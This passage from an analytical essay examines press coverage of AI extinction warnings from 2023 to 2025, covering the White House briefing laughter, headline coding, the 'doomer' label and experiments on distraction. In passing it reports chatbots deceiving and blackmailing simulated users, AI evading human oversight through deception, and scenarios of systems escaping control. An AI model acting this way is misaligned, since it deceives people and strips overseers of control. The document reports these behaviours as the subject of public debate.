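Doocy then said that an expert had warned that, without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked Jean-Pierre whether she would agree "that does not sound good". The transcriber marked laughter in the room and then from Jean-Pierre, who told him his delivery was "quite something". The transcriber marked no laughter when Doocy said, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre said that officials had seen the letter and understood the concerns, and that there was a process.

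Doocy then asked whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware. She answered that the administration was taking this "very seriously", but added that Doocy had described the risks "in a very dramatic way", and the room laughed again. Doocy asked what could be more dramatic than everyone dying. After two more rounds of laughter, she thanked him "for the drama" and moved on. The next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic", Russia's detention of the American journalist Evan Gershkovich.

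The transcript suggests that the White House laughter was about Doocy's delivery, not necessarily the idea of human extinction. The first laugh followed his deadpan understatement, and Jean-Pierre's first words were about how he had asked the question. Still, the joke let her avoid answering. She said "comprehensive process" five times but never said whether she thought the warning was wrong. The blueprint she cited covers topics such as data privacy and algorithmic discrimination, and none of its five principles is about a system that resists correction.

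Doocy had also made the warning easier to laugh off. He left out Yudkowsky's condition that someone first builds a superhumanly smart AI, and he asked about self-awareness, which Yudkowsky had said the danger did not depend on.

Three outlets gave quite different accounts of the exchange. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* mentioned one laugh, by Jean-Pierre, and concentrated on the administration's silence. It quoted the essay at length, including the condition that Doocy had left out, and reported that the National Security Council had not commented after more than 24 hours. Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* presented the exchange as a comic performance about a "looming robot apocalypse". Its transcript has a laugh directly after the words about everyone dying, where the official transcript has none.

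In *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, Asher (2023) put the laugh in the *Independent*'s headline and wrote that Doocy had asked about "robots and the looming end of organised human life", though Doocy had not mentioned robots. Asher also confused the Future of Life Institute's letter with Yudkowsky's institute, and put Doocy's paraphrase in quotation marks as if Yudkowsky had written it. Both Asher and Mediaite gave the wrong day. These mistakes are small, but a reader of either article would have read about robots and a laugh without learning why anyone expected a machine to kill people.

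The laugh also prompted *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece for *New Scientist* by the AI researcher David Krueger. He wrote that Jean-Pierre could not suppress her laughter at the question of whether the worry was "crazy", and that "unfortunately, the answer is no". Most of the article is about his own field. Before 2012 he had assumed that other researchers had good reasons for not worrying about extinction. After ten years among them, he thought the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had disappointed them, so they had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and they dismissed outsiders who did ask as ignorant.

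Krueger argued that people's cognitive abilities let them take resources from other species, many of which died out, and that AI systems could do the same to people. To the objection that people would remain in charge of their tools, he replied that many might accept a 1 per cent risk of a system escaping and killing everyone in exchange for a 99 per cent chance of enormous wealth and power. If a hundred people each took that gamble independently, the chance of at least one escape would be about 63 per cent. The 1 per cent is an illustration, not an estimate, and his account of why researchers dismiss the danger is personal testimony. But he answered the question Jean-Pierre had avoided, and had the space to give reasons.

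### Eight headlines from one week

The codebook in the first section has four categories: alarm, ridicule, neutral report and rebuttal. The table applies them to headlines from the week that began on 29 March, to show how the codebook works and where it doesn't. Only the headline is coded, and only what the publication says in its own voice counts. The table includes The Verge's headline, which the blog JoeMyGod reproduced, and the headline of a *Daily Mail* article, one of five that Horváthová (2025) analysed closely in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*. It also includes a newsletter post by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

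| Publication | Headline | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Verge | "Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause on 'giant AI experiments'" | Neutral report | It attributes the demand to the signatories |
| Fortune | Musk and Wozniak among over 1,100 signing a call for a six-month ban (paraphrased) | Neutral report | It attributes the demand, though "ban" is stronger than "pause" |
| *Daily Mail* | "Could AI destroy humanity? Experts warn of 'catastrophic consequences'" | Alarm | The newspaper itself raises the question |
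| Time | "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" | Alarm | Yudkowsky speaks for himself |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter | "A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks" | Rebuttal | It gives a reason for rejecting the letter |
| Fox News | "White House responds to concerns about AI development" | Neutral report | It takes no view of the concerns |
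| *Independent* (Asher) | "Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks…" | Neutral report | The laugh is hers, not the newspaper's |
| Mediaite | "…Slaughter of All Life On Earth In Robot Apocalypse" | Ridicule | The exaggeration is the website's own |

The eight headlines are an illustration. They were easy to find, and three cover the same few minutes in one room, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common ridicule was that week.

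Two of the codes are debatable. Another coder could count the *Independent*'s headline as ridicule because it invites readers to laugh along, and Narayanan and Kapoor's because "sci-fi" is a mocking label. That coder would find three cases of ridicule where the table has one. The two coders would agree on six of the eight headlines, for a kappa of about 0.64, well below the 0.80 that Nisbet and Huge reached on their own variables.

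The headlines in The Verge, Fortune, Fox News and Time do not mention catastrophe. Excluding them leaves one headline in each category of the table and also raises the share of ridicule from an eighth to a quarter.

### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter but not its March 2023 letter. On 1 May Metz reported in the *New York Times* that Hinton was leaving Google so he could speak freely about the harm AI might do. On Twitter, Hinton denied leaving to criticise Google and said it had acted "very responsibly".

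Unlike Hawking and Musk, who in Galanos's terms were "expanding experts" carrying authority from one field into another, Hinton had helped invent the methods he was warning about. Reporters noticed the difference. The Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) opened by ironically calling the sounding of alarms about AI "a popular pastime", and gave as examples Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old statesman Henry Kissinger. The next sentence dropped the irony and explained that the concerns of insiders like Hinton were attracting particular attention.

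Within four days, the danger that reporters put first changed from people misusing AI to AI outsmarting people. On 1 May Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse AI, and quoted him on "bad actors", although he had told the *Times* that only a part of him regretted it. Two days later, O'Brien (2023) first noted that the scientists who had helped to build AI disagreed about its dangers, then quoted Hinton's remark that humanity's survival is threatened when "smart things can outsmart us". On 4 May Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, put Hinton's question "How do we survive that?" in the headline.

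Misuse and loss of control are different dangers, and only loss of control is the technical safety concern. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton had left Google partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about the relationship between human and digital intelligence. Someone who read only the first day's coverage could easily have missed the second reason.

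### The one-sentence statement and Time's cover

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed.

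The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, which said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might help. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. The statement proposed no remedy, so critics had nothing like Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal to attack. But the signatories gave no reasons either, so a reader could sign or reject the sentence without knowing the technical safety concern.

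The statement was short and hard to misquote, but some reporters still overstated it. The signatories had compared how much priority the risks deserved, not how large they were. On 31 May the *Independent* ran the headline "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had already made the same exaggeration in its headline, which placed the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". In Australia, Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* described the world's biggest creators of AI as "screaming in unison", though the statement was one calm sentence. A coder would mark "screaming" as alarm because it is the reporter's own word.

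Other writers replied with arguments. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, an essay that first appeared on The Conversation, called the fears "overblown and misdirected". It pointed out that Covid-19 had killed almost 7 million people and nuclear bombs probably more than 200,000, while AI was nowhere near being able to do such damage. It argued that existing systems could not plan the intermediate steps towards a goal and had too little access to critical infrastructure. This reasonably described the chatbots of 2023, but the signatories were worried about future systems. Three years later, the OpenAI agent behind "Skynet Day" showed that the point about planning was already out of date.

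The introduction to *Q&A* (2023), an interview in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, noted that some critics accused the industry of hyping the danger for its own benefit. But it argued that an unresolved dispute among experts was enough to make AI an existential question, and that journalists might have to get used to covering it as one. The interviewer asked John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, to forgive him for thinking of Skynet, and Mecklin then used Skynet himself to explain what superintelligence might mean.

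Time's cover of 12 June read "The End of Humanity", with the letters A and I glowing inside "humanity". A smaller line read, "How Real is the Risk?" TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring 'End of Humanity' Slammed as Fake News* collected reactions from Twitter. One user wrote "Tech doomers at it again", another called the cover inaccurate and dangerous, and a third recalled Time's cover about the Y2K computer bug. Others posted jokes about Elmo, the *Sesame Street* puppet. The headline's "Slammed" is based on a handful of unnamed users, who, like the voters in ITIF's Luddite contest, are a poor guide to public opinion.

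The cover was far more dramatic than at least one of the articles inside, so anyone who mocked it without opening the magazine was responding to a different claim. Hendrycks (2023), in *Survival of the Fittest*, asked readers to imagine a chief executive who gives an AI assistant a few emails to draft. The assistant does well, so the executive "promotes" it to running the whole inbox, then hands over more. In this scenario, people give up control one convenient step at a time.

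### Whose voices British newspapers carried

For her master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová searched a news database for British articles about AI as an existential risk from 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 30 May 2023. She found 423 and judged 196 of them relevant, from 33 newspapers. The weekly number of articles rose over the period and peaked in May.

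She grouped the 196 articles by features such as newspaper, political leaning and theme, and chose five that differed from each other, from the *Daily Mail*, the *Independent*, the *Guardian*, the *Times* and the Scottish *Herald*. She used critical discourse analysis, which treats language as a means of exercising power. She examined each article's wording, then how journalists had produced it and whom they quoted, and finally what social arrangements it supported.

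Horváthová found that the articles gave little space to how a catastrophe might happen. Journalists typically quoted an influential person on the danger and then moved on to jobs, China or regulation. The *Herald* briefly mentioned an "existential threat" before turning to Scottish industry and disinformation. Sam Altman, Musk and Hinton were the dominant voices. Specialists from outside computer science, the AI industry and government seldom appeared, and the articles cited only men from wealthy Western countries. One of the only women mentioned was the victim of a misused picture. Only the *Guardian*'s article, an opinion piece headed "The apocalypse isn't coming", really questioned the motives of those giving the warnings.

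Her finding about missing explanations is the most useful for judging credibility. A reader who sees the claim only as a quotation from a famous man can judge the man but not the argument. The pause letter and the extinction statement also lacked an explanation, so journalists who relied on them had no mechanism to report, although Yudkowsky's essay did contain one.

Horváthová's conclusion that the British press sensationalised the subject goes beyond her evidence. Five articles out of 196 cannot show how common a tone is, and she chose them for their variety. Under the four-way scheme, only the *Mail* article is clearly alarm. The *Guardian* article is a rebuttal, and the *Times* published two Oxford professors who argued that people were still in control. She also reports that most of the 196 articles mentioned the risk only in passing and that their attitudes ranged from support to criticism.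 She states that she opposes the focus on distant dangers and that another researcher might read the texts differently. Her definition of existential risk was broad enough to include autonomous weapons, which repeats the confusion that followed the weapons letter of 2015.

### Polls and experiments

Many Americans were worried about AI before the letter appeared. In January 2023 Monmouth University found that 55 per cent were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the human race's existence, up from 44 per cent in 2015. In a YouGov poll in early April, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults in mid-May, 61 per cent agreed that AI threatened humanity's future, 22 per cent disagreed and the rest were unsure.

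The pollsters asked different questions, so these figures do not show a fall in April and a rise in May. Agreeing that AI is a threat to humanity's future takes less conviction than being concerned that it will end the human race. The Center for AI Safety cited the 61 per cent as evidence of "growing public sentiment", but a single poll cannot show growth. Monmouth's comparison can show growth, but only over eight years, and its last poll came before the events of that spring.

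In mid-April the research group Rethink Priorities asked some 2,400 Americans what was most likely to cause human extinction. About 4 per cent chose AI and about 42 per cent chose nuclear war. In the same survey, 51 per cent favoured a pause on AI research and 25 per cent opposed it. Many people took the danger seriously enough to support a pause while ranking it well below nuclear war. No pollster appears to have asked about the briefing, so the effect of the laughter on the public is unknown.

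Experiments on humour offer some clues, though none described here is about AI. Paul Brewer, who also worked on the test of Skynet pictures, and Jessica McKnight published a study of climate change satire in 2017. They showed 288 students either an unrelated video or a segment in which the comedian John Oliver staged a debate between three climate sceptics and 97 scientists. Students who saw the debate became more certain that global warming was happening and that scientists agreed about it. But Oliver was mocking people who doubted the warning, whereas the laughter at the briefing may have been aimed at the warning itself.

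Robin Nabi and colleagues (2007) had students read comedians' routines on social issues. Those who found a routine funnier argued with it less, but they also tended to discount it as just a joke, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This suggests that Doocy's comic delivery could have made viewers less inclined to dispute the claim or to think about it afterwards.

Ridicule can also divide an audience. Ashley Anderson and colleagues (2014) gave 1,183 Americans the same balanced blog post about nanosilver, a new material with disputed risks. Some saw polite reader comments below the post, while others saw the same arguments with insults added. The insults pushed people further apart, depending on what they already thought of the technology. If mockery of AI warnings works the same way, a poll average could stay the same while believers and sceptics both became firmer in their views.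 The comparison is loose, however, because insults between strangers are much harsher than a chuckle in a briefing room.

Researchers could easily test the laughter's effect on viewers directly, because the exchange was recorded. They could show one group the unedited exchange, another a version with the laughter removed, and a third only Doocy's question, then ask each group how reasonable they found the warning and how likely they thought it was to come true.

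### The White House by October

Officials soon sounded more serious. On 4 May, five weeks after the briefing, Biden dropped in on a White House meeting with the heads of four AI companies and told them their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". On 30 October he signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The order did not mention extinction, but it listed "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" among the dangerous abilities, which is much closer to the technical safety concern than anything in the blueprint Jean-Pierre had cited.

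Other spoken remarks are a fairer comparison for the briefing than a legal text, which is always solemn. At the signing, Biden joked about a fake video of himself, which had made him wonder, "When the hell did I say that?" His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible*, in which the villain is a rogue AI, and had found plenty more to worry about. An official was now volunteering a science fiction scenario to explain the president's concern, seven months after one had drawn laughter at the March briefing.

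Two days after the signing, Vice-President Kamala Harris said in London that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger "the very existence of humanity". She did not joke about it, though she was describing people misusing AI, not a system escaping human control. She then asked whether it was not "existential for him" when an elderly man lost his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. The letters were not the only possible cause of the change in tone, since by then officials had also seen seven months of new AI products, met with companies and faced pressure from Congress.

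## The "doomer" label and the charge of distraction, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, as officials were starting to speak soberly about AI catastrophe, journalists were adopting a mocking word for the people who warned of it. The word "doomer" predates the argument about AI. By 2008 some members of internet forums about peak oil, the point when world oil production starts its final decline, called themselves doomers and were preparing for society to collapse. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew a cartoon Doomer, a man in his twenties who had "simply stopped trying". The word soon spread to people who thought it was too late to prevent a climate disaster. The cartoon associated the word with giving up, which fits AI campaigners badly, since they write books, lobby governments and ask for treaties.

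### "Doomer" in the news

In early June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, published a 7,000-word essay about a "wall of fear-mongering and doomerism". Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, reported the essay for Fortune under a headline that put "doomers" in quotation marks. CNBC did the same with "AI doomerism" in a report that Slashdot's *Marc Andreessen Criticizes 'AI Doomers'* reproduces, and both outlets thereby marked the word as someone else's. Andreessen also wrote that AI would no more come alive than a toaster would. The comparison is both a joke and an argument, so a coder would have to choose between ridicule and rebuttal. The argument does not address the technical safety concern, which does not require a machine to be alive.

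Five weeks later, the *New York Times* used the word without quotation marks. On 11 July, Roose (2023) described several weeks at Anthropic in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, and the newspaper added the headline "Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism". The label referred to Anthropic's staff, who were building a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT.

Writers disagree about what a doomer is. The explainer *What is an "AI doomer"?* separates people who think extinction plausible enough to make sacrifices to prevent, including many researchers and heads of AI companies, from people who think it highly probable, such as Yudkowsky. *Some reasons to not say "Doomer"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts how its writer had assumed that a doomer puts the chance of catastrophe above 80 per cent or so, then asked people at a party and heard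 several other definitions. The post mainly objects that the label turns a belief that evidence can change into an identity that people defend.

Writers use "doomer" descriptively when they are explaining a view that people actually hold, and mockingly when they use it in place of an answer or apply it to people who hold no such view. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, used it mockingly in 2025. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) reports that he applied the phrase "doomer cult" to people who wanted AI regulation and feared widespread job losses. A search of AI news for "doomer" would find both uses, so counting the word would be a poor way to measure ridicule.

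### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying, without giving an example, that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2023) likens the affair to an episode of the satirical television series *Silicon Valley*.

Without a clear explanation for Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, reporters attributed it to a clash of beliefs. On 19 November 2023, The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* called the dismissal the most dramatic sign yet of a divide between "doomers", who think unchecked AI poses an existential risk and want stricter rules, and "boomers", who play down the danger and stress progress. It acknowledged that the board's reasons were unclear. Within a day, The Asia Business Daily's *Altman Dismissal Crisis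 as Result of Culture War* had introduced the two labels to its Korean readers. The headline of The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023) presented doomerism as the cause without qualification. A comment from the University of Edinburgh observed that the lack of clarity had fuelled the speculation about ideology.

Altman returned within five days. In March 2024 OpenAI said a law firm's review had found that the board dismissed him over a loss of trust, not over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Two months later Helen Toner, a former board member, said Altman had given the board inaccurate information, including about the company's safety processes. Safety may therefore have been part of the dispute, but nobody has shown that fear of AI catastrophe caused the dismissal. The Daily Beast's headline nevertheless gave the impression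 that doomers had nearly wrecked a successful company.

Critics of the warnings also made three arguments, which people often confuse with one another. The first is that the warnings advertise the companies' products. The second is that the warnings come from a small, well-funded movement that reporters fail to identify. The third, the distraction hypothesis, is that the warnings draw attention away from harm that AI already does.

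### Do the warnings sell the product?

On 31 March 2023, two days after newspapers reported the pause letter, Brian Merchant argued in the Los Angeles Times that a company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful (*Afraid of AI?*, 2023). Fear need not put customers off, in his account, because they are buying "the fearsome power that your service promises" (quoted in Bjarnason, *Merchant*, 2023).

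After the extinction statement, *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (Wong, 2023) collected similar objections for the *Atlantic*. The linguist Emily Bender said the talk of extinction made the product seem "so powerful it might eliminate humanity", and asked why anyone who believed that would keep building it. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the companies' proposal for a new regulator "an attempt at regulatory sabotage", because the companies would shape the agency meant to restrain them. The critics' best evidence came from Altman himself, who told reporters in London, days after asking the Senate for regulation, that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if its rules were too strict.

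The Economist added a commercial reason for the divide. The companies that warned tended to be early leaders with plenty of money and closed models, while the boomers tended to be smaller or trying to catch up. Strict rules would cost a latecomer more than a leader. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* described a similar coincidence of warnings and commercial gain. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on five categories of existential risk, and 17 days later the company raised $30 billion.

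The marketing argument fails to explain where the idea of AI catastrophe came from. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false" to call the danger a corporate stunt, because researchers had worried about it for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He allowed that the chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. His answer to Bender's question was that the executives are frightened of what they are building, want somebody to stop the race, and do not expect anyone to.

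The charge of hype is harder to dismiss as an account of how companies use the idea of AI catastrophe. A post on LessWrong, *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype*, points out that Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI do not advertise doom, and argues that every company would do so if it worked. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, likewise told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI showing up. But xAI is an awkward example, because its owner, Elon Musk, has publicly warned about the dangers of AI. Companies also have different customers, so a warning could help a company that markets itself as cautious without helping one that markets itself as open. The post's better argument is that safety staff gave up pay when they resigned in order to speak.

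The fundraising coincidence is weak evidence, because large investments take longer than 17 days to negotiate and AI companies raise money often. Measuring whether warnings make customers or investors more willing to pay would settle the matter, but none of the critics has done so. The charge has persisted. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took an Anthropic researcher's warning for "fear marketing".

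In the 2026 *New York Times* essay *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, the computer scientist Cal Newport suggested that if companies kept making gloomy predictions, customers should "transform dread into ridicule" and ask what they were getting for their money. That is a fair question to ask a company selling AI, but it would not answer Krueger, who has nothing to sell.

### Who is warning, and who pays them?

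Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the press covers technology, asks reporters to look at the people behind the warnings. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she links many of them to two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalists, who gather around LessWrong and writers such as Yudkowsky, try to improve their reasoning. Effective altruists try to direct money to wherever it does the most good, and many concluded that even a small chance of extinction justifies spending a lot to prevent it. She names three rich backers, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and the convicted cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, and credits them with the spread of hundreds of organisations. The Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars through a cryptocurrency donation in 2021.

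Her evidence of influence includes a November 2024 boast by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, that its ideas had clearly influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Whenever journalists quote a warning, she asks them to say who is giving it, what ideas shaped it, and who pays for that person's work.

This is good advice, because readers who know that two apparently independent experts share a funder can weigh their agreement properly. Her claim of a blind spot is less certain. The *Washington Post* had published an article in mid-2023 on how elite universities "became fixated on the AI apocalypse", and *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such criticism, quotes the article's comparison of the movement's claims to religion. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) tied the "doomsaying" to effective altruism and Bankman-Fried that October, and The Economist named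 the movement a month later. Such articles may still be rare. Finding out would require counting how many stories in a sample that quotes warnings identify the speaker's affiliations, but Weiss-Blatt gives examples instead.

Her questions also apply to the other side. Andreessen, whom The Economist called the leader of the boomers, invests in start-ups that strict rules might hurt. But a funder's identity does not make an argument wrong. It matters most when readers have to take a speaker's word for something, such as a probability of doom, and much less when the speaker sets out steps that anyone can check. Stuart Russell's argument about mismatched goals would have the same weaknesses even if Tallinn had paid for it.

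Weiss-Blatt also groups together very different things when she describes where the movement's thinking leads. Her list includes talk of burning down laboratories and shooting developers alongside air strikes on data centres. Yudkowsky proposed the air strikes as state policy, not as a threat from a private person.

### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Critics who work on bias, surveillance and labour have made the distraction argument most often. The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two others. On 31 March 2023 the four replied that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the choices of companies, and that it was dangerous to be distracted by an imagined utopia or apocalypse. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, told Wong in 2023 that the science fiction version "distracts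 us from those tractable areas that we could start working on today". She meant problems such as facial recognition that misidentifies black people and recruiting software that disfavours women.

The strongest form of the argument is about power as well as attention. Raji said officials listen when Altman describes the end of civilisation because it would hurt the privileged too, whereas present harms fall mainly on people whom officials find easy to ignore. Émile Torres, a historian of ideas about extinction, predicted in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) that the signatories would never sign a similar statement about the harm their companies were already doing. In an editorial that June, *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares AI companies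 with tobacco firms, which tried to delay regulation by calling for more research into present harm. It argues that AI executives delay regulation by pointing to future harm instead.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds gaps between them. Critics say that talk of extinction increased hype and investment, but the paper argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the talk and the investment. Even if the talk did raise investment, it would not follow that anyone neglected present harms. The paper grants, however, that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract from those harms.

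The policies of the time also look less lopsided than the argument predicts. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had sections on workers, civil rights and privacy as well as the rule about safety tests. The forum post *Attention on existential risk from AI* examines whether the newer worry took attention or resources from the older ones and concludes that it probably did not. But neither the order nor the post rules the effect out, because nobody can observe what officials would have done without the extinction statement.

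### The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

Part of the distraction hypothesis can be tested on readers. If people can worry only so much about AI, a story about extinction should make them think less about bias or job losses. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

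Each participant saw five headlines with their opening texts, or none. One group read only about catastrophe, another only about present harms, and another only about benefits. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated statements about three outcomes:

- Capability: how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, the problem
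- Likelihood: how probable it was within the next ten years
- Impact: how significant it would be if it happened

The table gives the change in average rating among people who read the catastrophe headlines, compared with people who read none. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing their 69 registered hypotheses. Without the correction, three or four would be likely to appear significant by chance.

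| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks, capability | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Catastrophic risks, capability | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| Present harms, capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Present harms, capability | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Present harms, likelihood | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms, impact | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

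Six of the seven figures in the four rows on present harms are positive, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts negative ones. Headlines about extinction slightly raised people's sense of what AI could do in general, including harm. Participants in every group also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the impact of present harms, the largest change in the table. It just missed significance after correction (p = .051). It also did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one picked at random. Judging from the reported p-value, the June result is consistent with a fall of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Chance would seldom produce such a large difference between the May and June results, and half of the May participants were British, so the effect of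 such headlines may differ between countries.

These results are strong evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which each reader swaps one worry for another. They provide little evidence about Raji's version, which concerns whom officials listen to. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention remain open questions. The experiments, in which people read five headlines in one sitting, also don't capture the tradeoff in a newsroom that sends its only technology reporter to cover an extinction letter and so has one fewer story about something else.

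Hoes announced the result on social media, writing that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". In a reply, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepted the finding and called her phrase "beyond obnoxious". Her post is an odd case for a codebook because Hoes used a mocking label while reporting evidence that helped the people it mocked. She was more measured in her remarks for the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

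### Belief, concern and trust

Hoes and Gilardi write about "concern", but their three questions measure belief, which is an estimate of what could happen. Concern is how much a risk troubles someone, or how high they would rank it among other problems. A passenger may think a crash very unlikely and still be afraid. Trust in the warner is a judgment about a person, and a reader may think Geoffrey Hinton is honest but wrong.

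A finding about the marketing argument, the movement argument or the distraction hypothesis doesn't settle the other two. The marketing and movement arguments both offer reasons to distrust the people giving the warnings, while the distraction hypothesis is about what worries people. None of the three directly addresses whether the technical safety concern is correct. The label "doomer" is also aimed at trust, because it describes the person giving the warning.

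In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University ran a survey experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025. They gave some Americans a 426-word mock news article on the benefits of AI, others a 405-word one on its risks, and a control group only a definition. These longer texts had clearer effects than the single sentences Bingaman and colleagues had used. On seven-point scales, the article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on daily life by 0.80 points, while the article on benefits raised them by 0.40. The article on risks also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21. The article on benefits did not weaken support for regulation.

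The article on risks also reduced trust in science by 0.22 points, as measured by a question about whether science solves problems or replaces them with new ones. That question did not measure trust in particular scientists. The articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education, so the experiment shows what alarming AI news can do but did not test news about extinction. The comparison with the control group is also imperfect, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. They ended with 1,330 people in the control group but only 829 and 877 in the other groups, who were probably more patient readers.

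Believing warnings about AI may lead people to distrust AI researchers. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that Americans thought worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they believed AI research was causing unintended consequences.

Concern does not reliably lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for campaigning or policy organisations, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk mobilised people least, and those about jobs, relationships and mental health did better. Campaigners may therefore have their own reasons to talk about present harms.

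### The book and the statement of autumn 2025

Wong wrote about the doomers in a different tone in his second *Atlantic* article, dated 21 August 2025. Its subtitle called them "more panicked—and harder to dismiss". He described *AI 2027*, a long scenario in which AI wipes out humanity, as "at once fastidious and fan-fictional". But he also listed tests in which chatbots had deceived and blackmailed simulated users, and he quoted Raji, who now thought today's failures could "blow up into bigger problems tomorrow". The two camps had moved closer together, partly because groups worried about extinction had taken up present harms such as deepfakes.

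On 16 September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book expands the case Yudkowsky made in *Time* in 2023 and again calls for a worldwide ban.

Reviewers used every tone in the codebook. In the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual, and reading it to being shut in with tiresome students on their first magic mushrooms. These comparisons ridicule the prose but don't address the reasoning. The *Guardian* put "how AI could kill us all" in the headline of David Shariatmadari's review, which a coder would mark as alarm, though the review mainly explained the argument. *New Scientist*, which had printed Krueger's warning in 2023, ran a rebuttal by Jacob Aron headlined "No, AI isn't going to kill us all, despite what this new book says". Steven Levy's article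 in *Wired* called the two men "The Doomers Who Insist AI Will Kill Us All". He interviewed them at length and was unconvinced, especially by their proposed remedy.

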